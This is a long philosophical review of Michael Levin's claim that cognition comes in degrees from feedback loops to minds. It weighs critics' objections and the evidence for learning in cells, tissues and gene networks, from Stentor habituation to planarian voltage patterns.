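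Choosing the right method can make a task vastly easier. Suppose that someone wants a pigeon to distinguish videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. She could try to read the images from the bird's neurons and then drive other neurons to make it peck a button, but nobody will manage that soon. Or she could reward the pigeon for correct answers, which works. People trained animals this way for thousands of years before they knew anything about brains. Levin argues that scientists have worried too much about seeing minds where there are none and too little about overlooking minds that exist. In his view, a biologist who assumes that a network of genes cannot learn will never try to train one, even though computer models of such networks do learn.

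This test can also rule out cognition, which is a point in its favour. Levin does not say that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because no theory of thermos cognition improves on thermodynamics. But Newton's laws are not enough to predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go.

Elsewhere he applies the test less strictly. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes "nano-goals" even to bowling balls. It counts following an energy gradient as a minimal goal, because someone building a roller coaster has to get the car up the hill but can trust it to come down by itself. But Newton's laws fully predict what a ball at the top of a hill will do, and a goal adds as little to that prediction as cognition adds to the physics of the thermos. If the ball passes the test, it is hard to see why the thermos fails. If both fail, the scale has a zero, which raises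 the question of what first rose above it.

Persuadability does not obviously measure a single quantity either. Resetting a target, giving rewards and offering reasons are different activities, and a person who responds to an argument isn't doing more of what a thermostat does when someone turns its dial. In a caption in his own essay, Levin compares such categories of agent to the elements of the periodic table, each with its own capabilities. The elements form a series, but one with no intermediates between neighbors such as hydrogen and helium.

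### The argument against a dividing line

Levin's case that no line separates real cognition from the merely apparent kind has roughly this form:

1. Every cognitive capacity has simpler precursors.
2. No parent that lacks cognition has offspring with it.
3. Engineers can build hybrids between any creature that has a cognitive capacity and any that lacks it.
4. So no line separates real cognition from apparent cognition.

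The claim about precursors is the best supported. Many components of brains are older than neurons, and hardly any biologist thinks that memory or planning appeared from nothing. But a "precursor" can be either a small amount of the later capacity or an ingredient that the later capacity needed. A light-sensitive patch is the first kind, because it gives an animal a little of what an eye gives it. Feathers are the second kind. They came before flight and helped make it possible, but feathered dinosaurs that never left the ground could not fly at all.

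*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* says that "whatever true goals and preferences are", they must have evolved from primitive, minimal versions. They must have evolved from something, but that precursor may not have been a simpler goal. The paper calls the simple homeostatic circuit the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. This comparison supports the opposite conclusion equally well, since stars make carbon from hydrogen by way of helium, and hydrogen is not a weak form of carbon.

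Levin's 2019 paper suggests that the electrical signalling by which brains move bodies may be an exaptation (a trait that evolution has put to a new use) of the slower signalling by which tissues control their shape. The older signalling could have been an ingredient of minds without being a simple mind itself. Levin would answer that shaping a body was already a form of problem-solving, so evolution moved an old capacity into a new setting. Because descent from the older signalling is consistent with both readings, evidence for his has to come from experiments on tissues.

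A similar question arises for representation. Fred Adams has criticised approaches that start from biology for counting too much as cognition. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims responds by placing intentionality, the property of being about something, on a continuum. To support Levin, that continuum would need to include states that are slightly about something, not only states that later helped make intentionality possible.

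Levin's premise, that a parent without cognition never has offspring with it, is plausible for any single birth. Now suppose that an early cell in a living person's ancestry had no cognition. By the premise, its offspring had none either, and the same step applies to each later generation down to the living person. That person would then have no cognition, which is absurd.

Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap. The same reasoning would prove that nobody ever grows old, because nobody becomes old in a single second. One response is that C(0) was true and the early cell had cognition. Another is that the premise is false somewhere, so that for some parent and child, one had cognition and the other did not, however little they differed. The usual response is that C(n) is neither clearly true nor clearly false for many of the generations in the middle. The premise alone doesn't settle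 which response is right. Levin prefers to say that cognition comes in degrees all the way down, but someone who thinks the early cell had none can treat the middle generations as unclear cases and agree with him that no single birth marked the change.

Levin makes the same argument about embryos, where anyone can observe the transition. "Each one of us has taken that journey from chemistry and physics" to a complex mind, he told Matthew Segall, a philosopher sympathetic to his work, who quotes the remark in *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024). The *Frequently Asked Questions* challenge anyone who thinks the egg had no goals to say when a person's goals arrived. A critic can reply that they arrived gradually, over weeks or months, as the embryo's heartbeat and face did, and that the egg need not have had goals even to a small degree.

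Evolution can also make sudden jumps. When a plant seedling ends up with twice its parents' number of chromosomes, it often cannot breed with them, so a new species may begin in one generation. Nobody has found a comparable jump in cognition. Levin cautiously writes that transitions between levels of cognition "have not been shown to be binary", or fast compared with an individual's life. That still allows for a change over a thousand generations, which would be too slow for any parent to notice but would look instantaneous in the fossil record.

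Levin imagines a series of cyborgs, ranging from a human brain that controls an assistive device (95% human, 5% robot) to a robot with some cultured human brain cells (5% human, 95% robot). He asks how many living cells the robot needs before their "true" cognition spreads to the whole. No number seems right, and he concludes that no such threshold exists.

Engineers have connected living neurons to machines, and one team taught a dish of neurons to fly a flight simulator. Building a complete series of hybrids between any two creatures would go much further. In *The Cyborg Myth*, the systems biologist Johannes Jaeger objects to a related thought experiment from Hans Moravec and David Chalmers, in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial devices. He argues that nobody can list everything a neuron does, so nobody can know that a device does the same. Each replacement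 is also a separate event that takes time, and the mind might be lost at a particular one. We would have to do the experiment to find out. His doubt about matching functions matters less for Levin, whose hybrids only have to be hard to classify and don't need to preserve anybody's mind. The possibility of a sudden loss matters more, because a sudden change could happen somewhere in the series even if we couldn't say where.

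Even if the series were perfectly smooth, one end could still lack what the other has. Wine and water mix in any proportion, and no single drop of water turns the mixture from wine into something else, but pure water still contains no wine. The percentage of living cells is also an odd measure for Levin to use, since he holds that a mind can be made of any material. If he is right, a series that varies the material tells us little about how cognition varies. The cyborgs are a better argument against his usual opponents, who say that only living, evolved things really care about anything and so need to explain the half-living robot.

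There may well be no line between real and apparent cognition, but the two could still differ in kind. A tadpole breathes through gills, the frog it becomes breathes through lungs, and for a while the animal uses both. The change doesn't happen at any one moment, but breathing with lungs is a different process from breathing with gills, not a greater amount of it.

Levin sometimes claims only what this argument supports. In an interview with Thought Economics, he accepted that different parts of the continuum can have their own names. But he also says there is no absolute distinction between a system that knows something and one that "knows" it in quotation marks, only a difference in how useful it is to describe the system as knowing. This stronger claim rests more on his adaptation of the intentional stance than on the examples of ancestors, embryos or cyborgs.

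### Real goals and useful descriptions

Levin writes about goals in two ways that are hard to combine. Sometimes he treats them as something cells simply have, and says he takes cells' goals, preferences and memories so seriously that he has staked his laboratory career on them. Elsewhere, he treats goals as dependent on the observer. The Levin Lab glossary states that competency, the ability to solve problems, has no "unique, objective, correct value" and reflects what some observer has managed to detect.

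The evolutionary story seems to need goals that exist whether or not anyone describes them. Bacteria were climbing chemical gradients billions of years before any scientist found it useful to describe them as seeking food. If a system has a goal only when an observer finds it useful to describe it that way, it is unclear how those early goals could have grown into ours. Levin answers that observers include parasites, other members of the species and the system itself. Early cells could then have had observers, but these observers are agents too. The first agent would therefore have had to observe itself, and a few feedback loops in a membrane may be too simple to do that.

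In *Living Things Are Not Machines*, Levin replies that no single description has to be the true one. He holds that all such terms, mental and mechanical alike, are proposals for how to interact with a system, not claims about what it is. Treating a body as a machine works well for an orthopaedic surgeon but would work badly for a psychoanalyst. Not all proposals are equally good, because a proposal can fail in the laboratory. In its abstract, *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025), which Levin co-wrote, also describes its approach as pragmatist and applies it to the hypothesis that life and mind are fundamentally the same problem.

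This reply partly resolves the difficulty, because a fact can be relative to something and still be a fact. Whether a cliff is climbable depends on the climber, but deciding that it is climbable doesn't make it so. Levin could likewise say that early bacteria had goals because goal-based methods would have worked on them if anyone had tried them. This claim is about the bacteria, so it could be true before there were observers.

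This reading, though, makes gradualism too easy to establish. Almost any description can be more or less useful, so if cognition is whatever a cognitive description usefully captures, it will come in degrees whatever the history of life was like. A pragmatist also can't rule out a sharp line in advance. If biologists made better discoveries by treating organisms and machines as different in kind, then by Levin's own standard they should do so. He predicts that they won't, because the division discourages them from looking for learning and memory in unfamiliar materials. He may be right, but that is a prediction about which assumptions help research. It also leaves Deacon's question unanswered, because a method can work very well on a system to which nothing matters.

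### Jaeger's objection

Jaeger attacked Levin's framework, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (TAME), in a caustic blog post called "Why TAME is lame". According to Segall, Jaeger's main scientific complaint is that Levin exaggerates the role of bioelectric fields (patterns of voltage across tissues) in development and especially in evolution. Jaeger also thinks that Levin's laboratory work presupposes a particular metaphysics. Segall replies that the results so far justify further tests, and that Levin attributes minds to simple systems only as a tool for making predictions.

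The complaint about bioelectricity could be correct without weakening gradualism much. Levin says his scheme would apply to any mechanism that lets cells share information, whether electrical, chemical or physical, and that people can test his hypotheses about voltage without believing in minds everywhere.

Jaeger (2023) raises a deeper problem in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. *The Cyborg Myth* distinguishes this self-manufacture, which is close to Mossio and Bich's closure of constraints, from feedback, which only regulates the flow among existing processes. Jaeger is writing about mind uploading there, but the point also applies to Levin's "atom". A thermostat is a complete homeostatic loop but makes none of its own parts, so if goals depend on self-manufacture, combining any number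 of such loops will not produce a goal.

Levin can reply that his sequence begins with loops inside living cells, which do belong to a self-manufacturing system. But then the smallest unit of goal-seeking is the cell, not the loop, and the comparison with thermostats becomes much less relevant. Jaeger considers it astronomically improbable that all of a cell's processes started together, and says we must look for a path with smaller steps. He can therefore accept a gradual origin of life and still hold that organisms and machines belong to different categories.

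### Minds that evolution did not make

Levin's more recent work challenges the gradual account in another way. The subtitle of his preprint *Ingressing Minds* (2025) refers to "causal patterns beyond genetics and environment". According to the Levin Lab glossary, he proposes a "Platonic space" of non-physical patterns that neither evolution nor physics determines, but that affect physical events. The simplest of these patterns are mathematical facts, and the more complex ones include kinds of minds. In his view, bodies are interfaces through which the patterns enter, or "ingress" into, the physical world.

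Levin illustrates this with a triangle. Suppose an organism can survive only if it has a triangular part of a particular shape. Once two of the angles have evolved, the third needs no further selection, because the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Levin asks where that shortcut came from. In a comment on Segall's essay, Nathan Sweet accepts the geometry but rejects the inference. If an engineer said that her algorithm searches a realm of eternal bridges, Sweet would ask whether this changes any prediction about which bridges it finds. The same question arises under Levin's own standard of usefulness. He answers with a research programme of building living things with no evolutionary history of their own, observing what they do, and using them as a "periscope", his term in *A Cure For Mind-Blindness*, for mapping the space. Observers who see something unexpected will still have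 to show that ordinary physics and the cells' own past don't explain it.

Some of the gradual account could survive. *Platonic Space, by Michael Levin (2025)* quotes a passage in which Levin presumes that the space is ordered and has a metric, a measure of distance between patterns. Similar bodies might then give access to similar patterns, and minds would still form a continuous series. But this isn't guaranteed, since many mathematical structures have no intermediate forms. A polygon can have three sides or four, but not three and a half. A small change in a body might therefore give access to a very different pattern, and a child could have a capacity that its parent lacked.

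Levin's explanation of where minds come from has also changed. His 2019 paper started from the assumption that "every capacity has a natural history and emerged from simpler variants", and it described minds as the product of evolution, which enlarged the goals of simple cells. According to the summary in Closer To Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he now holds that we do not make conscious minds, either as embryos or as engineers, but only help them enter through the interfaces we build. On this newer view, bodies still have a natural history, but the patterns that enter through them do not.

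## Whether problem-solving by cells and tissues is cognition

Levin's sequence from feedback loops to minds depends on claims about what cells can do. If a cell learns only in the sense that a shoe "learns" the shape of a foot, it is a poor starting point for a history of learning. Researchers in the programme called basal cognition look for learning, memory and problem-solving in cells, tissues and organisms with simple nervous systems or none. Some of their results are secure, but the ones that matter most to gradualists are the most disputed.

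### Habituation

*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism large enough to see with the naked eye. It contracts when jolted, but stops contracting if the jolts continue. Psychologists call this habituation and regard it as the simplest form of learning. The review *Learning in single cell organisms* (2021) accepts that habituation occurs in slime moulds and in ciliates, the group of hair-covered cells that includes *Stentor*.

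Habituation requires only a very simple mechanism. Suppose that each jolt adds one unit to a chemical store, that a fifth of the store leaks away before the next jolt, and that the cell contracts with probability 1/(1 + x), where x is the amount in the store just before the jolt. The first jolt always causes a contraction. The probability drops to 56% at the second jolt and 30% at the fifth, and eventually levels off at 20%. If the jolts stop, the store drains and the response returns. If the time between jolts is doubled, more leaks away between them and the probability levels off at 36%.

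An animal that has habituated and then recovered often habituates faster the next time. Real *Stentor* cells show this effect, called potentiation, but this store cannot. Once drained, it holds no trace of the earlier jolts, so it would habituate no faster the second time. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* examined potentiation in individual cells and found that it was separate from recovery, which suggests a chain of leaky stores rather than one. This makes the cell's memory more like an animal's, but a few linked chemical reactions could still provide it.

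The chemistry of habituation in *Stentor* is only partly like an animal's. UCSF's announcement *No Brain Required* (2026) attributes this habituation to molecular machinery like that of human neurons. But the study behind the announcement, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), found that drugs that stop a cell from making new proteins sped up habituation in *Stentor*, contrary to their effects in animals. Similar molecules may therefore do different jobs in *Stentor* and in animals.

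### Conditioning in single cells

Habituation only weakens a response that already exists. In Pavlovian conditioning, an organism starts to respond to something neutral, such as a bell, because it predicts something that matters, such as food. In 1952 the psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported conditioning in *Paramecium aurelia*, a ciliate that eats bacteria. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues set out to rehabilitate her work in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021).

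Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into a culture of paramecia, coating it with bacteria on every third training trial. Afterwards, more cells clung to a clean wire than before training, and more than in an untrained group. Cells exposed only to clean wires did not change in this way. The effect lasted at least three hours when Gelber spaced out the training sessions, but not when she held them close together. In later work it lasted up to twelve hours. The effect disappeared when she tested the cells in the dark. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium* suggests that the cells may have been attracted to a reflection or shadow cast by the wire.

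Her critic Donald Jensen proposed a simpler explanation, that the coated wire left bacteria in the fluid and the paramecia gathered where the food was. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the fluid between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got the same result, but the effect vanished when they stirred the culture vigorously before a further test.

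Gershman and colleagues think this could still be learning. Animals stop responding to a signal if food turns up just as often without it, and stirring would have spread the food around so that the wire no longer marked it. That is possible, although a single stir gives a cell little time to learn that the wire and the food are no longer linked. The stirring might also have disturbed the cells. The psychologist James McConnell remarked that a well-trained rat might not run its maze either if someone had just shaken it. Katz and Deterline therefore ruled out neither learning nor Jensen's explanation. A better test would move trained and untrained cells into fresh fluid without bacteria before offering either group the wire.

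Without the right control, other changes in behaviour can also easily be mistaken for learning. Paramecia in a narrow tube get faster at escaping from its lower end, as if they had learned that swimming down brings relief. In a similar experiment on *Stentor*, the cells swam downwards more often even when the exit was at the top. A 1979 experiment on paramecia had a much better control. The cells came to avoid a vibration that signalled something unpleasant, but not when the two were timed independently.

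Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021), in *Where Association Ends*, reviewed this literature and were more sceptical than Gershman and colleagues were in the same year. They found growing evidence of associative learning in many groups of invertebrates, but no adequate evidence in single-celled organisms after more than a century of experiments on paramecia and the slime mould *Physarum*. They also rejected recent claims of associative learning in plants. Colaço (2023), in *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans*, notes that a follow-up failed to replicate the best-known plant study, which used peas.

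Researchers keep reporting new evidence of conditioning in single cells. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, paired an electric field with a chemical that attracts amoebae. According to the review *Cell Motility and Cancer*, they tracked more than 700 cells of two species, which acquired a new response to the field and later lost it. In 2026, Refractor reported on a preprint that claims associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus*. These studies make Loy and colleagues' conclusion less secure, but the question won't be settled until other laboratories have repeated the experiments with strict controls.

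Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, accept that such experiments are difficult, but argue that holding cells to criteria developed for animals with brains begs the question. This objection is fair if the criterion is having synapses, but less fair as a reply to Loy and colleagues, because a random-pairing control tests for something that doesn't require a brain by definition. It tests whether an organism has learned a relation between two events or merely reacted to each of them, which matters as much for an amoeba as for a rat.

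### Memory in human cells and gene networks

Students who spread out their revision remember more than those who cram, and many other animals show the same spacing effect. Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, found a version of it in two lines of cultured cells. One line came from a neuroblastoma, a tumour of immature nerve cells. The other came from human kidney, as Quanta Magazine's *What Can a Cell Remember* (2025) describes, and is the clearer example of a non-neural cell.

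The team gave the cells a gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and put it under the control of CREB, a protein that neurons use in forming long-term memories. "Training" consisted of three-minute pulses of drugs that activate the signalling pathways leading to CREB. After four hours, neuroblastoma cells given four pulses ten minutes apart had about 1.4 times as much luciferase as those given a single pulse, and after a day they had 2.8 times as much. This luciferase breaks down quickly, so the cells must still have been making it long after the drugs were gone.

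Four pulses also deliver more of the drug than one, so the crucial comparison was with a single twelve-minute pulse, which gave the same total exposure. Its effect was significantly weaker. Two pulses timed to match the first and last of the four produced no lasting effect, so the cells were not just responding to the length of the session. Blocking CREB, or an enzyme called ERK that helps to activate it, eliminated the advantage of spacing.

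These controls are much stronger than Gelber's, but the experiment measured a glow, not a behaviour. Gershman and colleagues define learning broadly, as a lasting and adaptive change in what an organism does as a result of experience. The glow did not benefit the kidney cells, and Kukushkin and colleagues call it a proxy for memory. In a popular account, *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells*, the team goes further and writes of "a deep continuity of learning across all cell types". The results fit equally well with the possibility that cells may have an old mechanism for detecting the timing of signals, which neurons later used to build memory. That mechanism would be a component of memory rather than a small amount of it.

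Gene networks are simpler still. Their genes switch one another on and off, and a researcher can simulate this on a computer and try to condition the network as Pavlov conditioned dogs. One gene stands for the food, another for the bell and a third for the salivation. At first, only the food gene triggers the response. After the researcher stimulates the food and bell genes together, the bell gene can trigger it alone, although the connections between the genes have not changed.

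Fixed wiring can do this with a fourth gene, M, that switches on when the bell and food genes are active together and then keeps itself on. The response gene would switch on if the food gene is active, or if the bell gene and M both are. Before training, M is off, so the bell has no effect. A single pairing turns M on, and from then on the bell alone triggers the response. But this network would fail the random-pairing control, because one coincidence turns M on for good, whether or not the bell predicts the food.

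Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, found that conditioning also increases a network's causal emergence, which is roughly the extent to which the state of the whole network influences its future beyond what its parts do separately. A later preprint, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, reports that further stimuli can erase a memory without altering any connections, and that the increase in causal emergence outlasts the memory. If so, the increase is not itself the memory. The preprint also suggests that some drugs may stop working because a patient's gene networks have habituated to them, and that the right series of stimuli might reverse this. So far, these results come only from mathematical models, so they show that real gene networks could learn but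 not that they do.

### Representations that can be false

The philosopher Fred Adams can accept all these findings and still deny that they concern cognition. As Chis-Ciure and Levin summarise his view, cognition needs representations that are about something, can be false, and present things under a particular aspect. For example, a woman may long to meet a novel's author and dread meeting her new neighbour because she doesn't know that they are the same person. A bacterium swims towards MeAsp, the indigestible compound that resembles aspartate, because its receptors bind both molecules. Nothing in the cell distinguishes mistaking MeAsp for food from detecting something that fits the receptor, so Adams would call this sensing and responding rather than thinking.

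Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with the example of planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. If someone cuts off a worm's head and tail, the middle piece normally grows one new head. The pattern of voltages across the worm's tissues helps determine how many heads grow. Researchers can see this pattern with a fluorescent dye, and they altered it with a drug that lets charged particles cross cell membranes. The treated worms still had one head, and the genes that mark the head end were active only there. But when the researchers cut these worms, the pieces grew into two-headed worms, which produced more two-headed worms when they were cut again.

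Chis-Ciure and Levin call the voltage pattern a memory of the correct body, which the worm uses only if it is injured. They argue that the pattern represents something other than the worm's current body, because a one-headed worm can carry a two-headed pattern. The pattern is a better candidate for a representation than the set point of *E. coli*, because it is a separate state that researchers can observe and change, and it guides what the cells do later.

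It is less clear that the pattern can be false. A builder's plan for a two-storey house is not made false by the house still having one storey, though it would be false as a picture of the house as it stands. The voltage pattern seems to be like the plan, since it affects what the cells will make, not what they register about the existing head. A thermostat set to 25 °C in a room at 20 °C also stores a state that does not yet exist. Chis-Ciure and Levin add that tissues sometimes misread their patterns and grow abnormally as a result. Misreading would come closer to what Adams requires, but a misshapen worm might equally come from cells that failed to carry out the plan. An experimenter would need separate evidence of how the cells had read the pattern to tell the two apart.

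Sims agrees with Adams that cognition must be about something but denies that it must involve concepts. He places states on a continuum according to how far into the future they are directed. At the weak end are internal processes that prepare an organism for conditions it has not yet met and must reach or avoid to survive. At the strong end are concepts that a thinker can use when their objects are absent. Sims argues that cognitive scientists already study processes all along this continuum, so Adams's criterion would exclude much of the discipline Adams wants to protect.

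This is a good argument against letting Adams's criterion define the field, but it does not show that the whole range is one kind of thing. Sciences often study things related to their main subject, as when cardiologists study cholesterol without thinking it is part of the heart. Sims's scale has the same limitation as Levin's light cone, since it would look smooth even if the use of concepts were something new.

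Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, avoid some of this dispute by describing basal cognition as a method and not a kind of cognition. Biologists often look for the simplest organism that shows some process, work out the principles there, and then test them on more complex organisms. A biologist can study habituation in *Stentor* this way without deciding whether *Stentor* thinks. But they also define cognition as all the processes by which an organism acquires, stores and uses information, and conclude from this definition that everything alive has it. The success of the method would not establish that conclusion.

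Colaço worries that such broad definitions make "cognitive" an honorific, a way of saying that a system deserves study. He suggests that research on cells can avoid this by teaching us something about human cognition. Gershman and colleagues propose one way it could do so. Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores memories in the connections between neurons. A paramecium has no such connections, so if it can be conditioned, it must store the memory in molecules inside the cell, and our neurons might have inherited this mechanism. That would change our view of human memory, which is one reason it matters whether Gelber was right.

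### Efficiency over chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin try to escape the argument about words by measuring how well organisms solve problems. They adapt a framework that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed for human and computer problem-solving. A problem consists of a set of possible states, the moves between them, the constraints that forbid some moves, a way of scoring the states, and a horizon, which is how many steps ahead the solver looks. The measure compares the expected cost of reaching the goal by wandering at random with the expected cost of the organism's own route:

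K = log₁₀(cost of random search / cost of the organism's search)

An organism that does no better than chance scores 0. One that is 200 times as efficient as chance scores log₁₀ 200, or about 2.3, and each extra point means a tenfold gain in efficiency. When a task has independent stages, the gains multiply, so the total score is the sum of the scores for each stage.

Their simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. They estimate how long the amoeba would take to cover 100 micrometres by chance by dividing the square of the distance by the rate at which an undirected cell spreads out, 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. With the signal, the amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as fast and scores between 2.18 and 2.30. A different standard formula for random walks halves the estimated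 time by chance and reduces the score by 0.3.

In this example K rises with the distance, although Chis-Ciure and Levin say that it corrects for the difficulty of the task. This is because a random walker's time grows with the square of the distance, while a directed crawler's time grows only in proportion to it. Over a millimetre, the same amoeba with the same abilities would score 3.2 to 3.3 if it could follow the signal that far. K therefore describes a cell on a particular task, and comparing the scores of different organisms on different tasks means very little.

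The flatworm's score comes from an experiment with barium, which blocks certain channels in cell membranes. In a barium solution, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal heads that could tolerate barium. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 catalogued gene sequences were either more active or less active than usual. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in just ten of these. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worms needed 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which gives a score of about 21.

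Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, but it assumes that only one combination works. If a billion combinations worked, the score would drop to about 12. The calculation also assumes that partial success doesn't help the random search. Suppose instead that each of the ten changes helps a little by itself and that a cell keeps any change that helps. The stem cells could then test all 2,700 genes separately in a single 30-hour cycle. The worm would then score about −1.5, worse than blind trial and error, though mainly because it also had to grow a head. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the random search it is compared with, and here the choice of search changes K by more than twenty points.

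A high score need not indicate intelligence in any case. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, yet many proteins fold in a second or less. A protein that folded in one second would score nearly 35, far above the flatworm. The forces between its parts pull it towards the right shape, and natural selection has favoured chains that fold reliably, so any searching took place over many generations of organisms rather than during folding.

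The amoeba's speed may likewise show how well natural selection has fitted it to a familiar task, since its ancestors met chemical gradients for millions of years. K cannot distinguish this from intelligence, because it counts only the resources the organism uses in its own search. Barium is a better test, since flatworms would rarely have met it in nature and are unlikely to have evolved a specific response to it. Even so, the worm may not have searched through combinations of genes. If its cells had a feedback loop that kept changing the production of membrane channels until their voltage returned to normal, it could deal with many poisons that no ancestor had met.

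Chis-Ciure and Levin start from William James's definition of intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it. To test for intelligence in this sense, researchers would block an organism's usual means and see whether it found another. K, however, can be high even for a system that has only one route to its goal. To test for learning, they would give the worms barium twice. Tolerant worms lost their tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, and a second dose destroyed their heads within a day. If they then grew tolerant heads faster than the first time, something in them would have kept a record of the solution.

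It is also doubtful that the horizon measures prediction. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the amoeba a horizon of about one step and the flatworm about 22,000, and describe the difference as a huge gain in predictive depth. The flatworm's figure is the length of one phase of its stem cells' division, about six hours, in one-second steps. But a process can take that long without predicting anything. A candle that burns for six hours would have the same horizon by this calculation.

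### Functions and lineages

The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects to assigning the same cognitive functions to very different organisms. Biologists usually identify traits partly by descent. A bat's wing and a butterfly's wing are both used for flight, but they are different traits because they evolved separately and from different parts. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, Figdor holds that cognitive functions likewise evolve together with the structures that carry them out. If she is right, a flatworm's voltages and a person's recollections are not the same function just because the word "memory" fits both.

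Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with Levin's view that mental terms are proposals for how to deal with a system. This misses her point, since a method can work equally well on two unrelated things, just as lift and drag explain both kinds of wing. Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that their calculations use measured properties of real cells, so the functions stay tied to particular bodies. But K reduces all those properties to one number, which puts the amoeba and the flatworm on a common scale whatever their histories.

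Shared descent gives them a stronger reply. Gershman and colleagues list molecules involved in animal memory that have relatives in ciliates, including calmodulin and the enzyme family that includes ERK. In these components, at least, the resemblance between a paramecium and a person is inherited. But a shared molecule may not have kept the same function, and the drugs that speed up habituation in *Stentor* give reason for caution. Figdor's standard allows for real continuity, but researchers would have to trace the descent of each function as well as its molecules.

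In *On the Prospects of Basal Cognition Research Becoming Fully Evolutionary*, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) argue that basal cognition research need not wait for an agreed definition of cognition. Biologists have made progress in studying how development evolved, even though "development" is also a loaded word for a loose collection of processes. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims think this comparison counts against sweeping scepticism, but they add a caution to each promising feature they find in basal cognition.

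### What the idea of agency adds

In *Biological agency*, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue against the broader idea that all organisms are agents. They argue that it has produced no research programme of its own and that natural selection for complex feedback mechanisms explains the same facts better. They also suspect that it is circular. If a bacterium's goal is just whatever its behaviour tends to achieve, the goal cannot explain the behaviour. To avoid this, biologists would need evidence of the goal that is independent of the outcome, and DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that biologists can get it without appealing to natural selection.

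In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball thinks that this mistakes a phenomenon for a theory. He compares agency to photosynthesis, a concept nobody rejects just because chemists can describe each of its reactions. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not why a particular hare turned left, which depends on the ground, how tired the hare is and how close the fox has come. Ball responds to the charge of circularity by pointing out that a fox is trying to catch the hare even when it fails, and that the brain circuits that govern the chase can be studied.

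Ball is right that an evolutionary origin does not explain how something works, but DiFrisco and Gawne invoke feedback mechanisms as well as selection, and those mechanisms could explain why the hare turned left. It is still disputed whether grouping the mechanisms of hares, bacteria and viruses under one heading is useful. A single term for photosynthesis is justified because its instances share a good deal of chemistry. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), Ball concedes that no proper theory of agency exists yet. In the same essay, Okasha says that "agency" often seems to be just a fancy synonym for plasticity, and the neuroscientist Henry Potter says that the main task is to find ways of measuring agency's different dimensions.

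More specific psychological concepts have already proved useful. Kukushkin and colleagues compared four short pulses with one long pulse because psychologists had found that spacing helps people and animals to remember, and they learned something about kidney cells as a result. Unlike agency, which has no standard test yet, spacing can be tested in the same way in any cell or animal that can respond to a signal.

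## How gradual change can produce a new kind of goal-directedness

A smooth history can produce something different in kind, and one short equation shows how. Suppose that a quantity x, measured from some middle level, changes at the rate

dx/dt = rx − x³

where r is a property of the system that can change smoothly, such as how strongly a chemical promotes its own production. If r is negative, both terms push x back towards zero, so the system has one resting state and returns to it after every disturbance. If r is positive, the first term pushes x away from zero until the second term, which grows faster, balances it. This happens where x² = r. At r = 0.25, the system therefore rests at either 0.5 or −0.5. It can also balance at zero, but only as a pencil balances on its tip.

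A system with two resting states can store one bit of information. Suppose an outside signal adds 0.1 to the rate of change for ten units of time. At r = −0.25, x rises to nearly 0.3 and then falls back to zero, so the signal leaves no trace. At r = 0.25, the same signal pushes a system resting at −0.5 past zero. The system then moves to 0.5 by itself and stays there, so anyone who reads x later can tell that the signal came. No system with r below zero can keep such a record, however close r is to zero.

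A gradualist can answer that the memory is almost useless at first. Suppose random noise also jostles x, and would by itself add 0.004 to its variance per unit of time. The standard formula for such systems gives an average wait before noise flips the bit of about 3,300 units of time when r = 0.2, 44,000 when r = 0.25 and 1.1 million when r = 0.3. When r is just above zero, the system would lose the bit almost as soon as it stored it. So although the number of resting states jumps from one to two, the time for which the system can store a bit grows smoothly.

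A slight bias makes the change easier to miss. If something permanently adds 0.01 to the rate of change, the original resting state drifts upwards as r increases. When r reaches 0.088, a second resting state appears some distance away, at about −0.17. A system in the original state behaves much as before, and its new capacity has no effect until something pushes it into the second state.

The model shows that gradual change can add a new capacity, but not that any step in the evolution of minds took this form. Many equations contain no such jump. For example, the resting temperature of a room with a proportional heater rises smoothly with the heater's strength and never splits into two values. A stored bit is also not a goal, because its two states represent nothing unless another part of the system uses them, and neither state is better for the system than the other.

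### Telling a represented goal from a set point

A set point and a represented goal can produce the same behaviour, so telling them apart takes an experiment. The set point of *E. coli* affects the cell only through how far the cell currently is from it. An animal that represented its goal could learn in one place that the outcome had become worthless, then return to where it had worked for that outcome and stop working for it without having to try again first.

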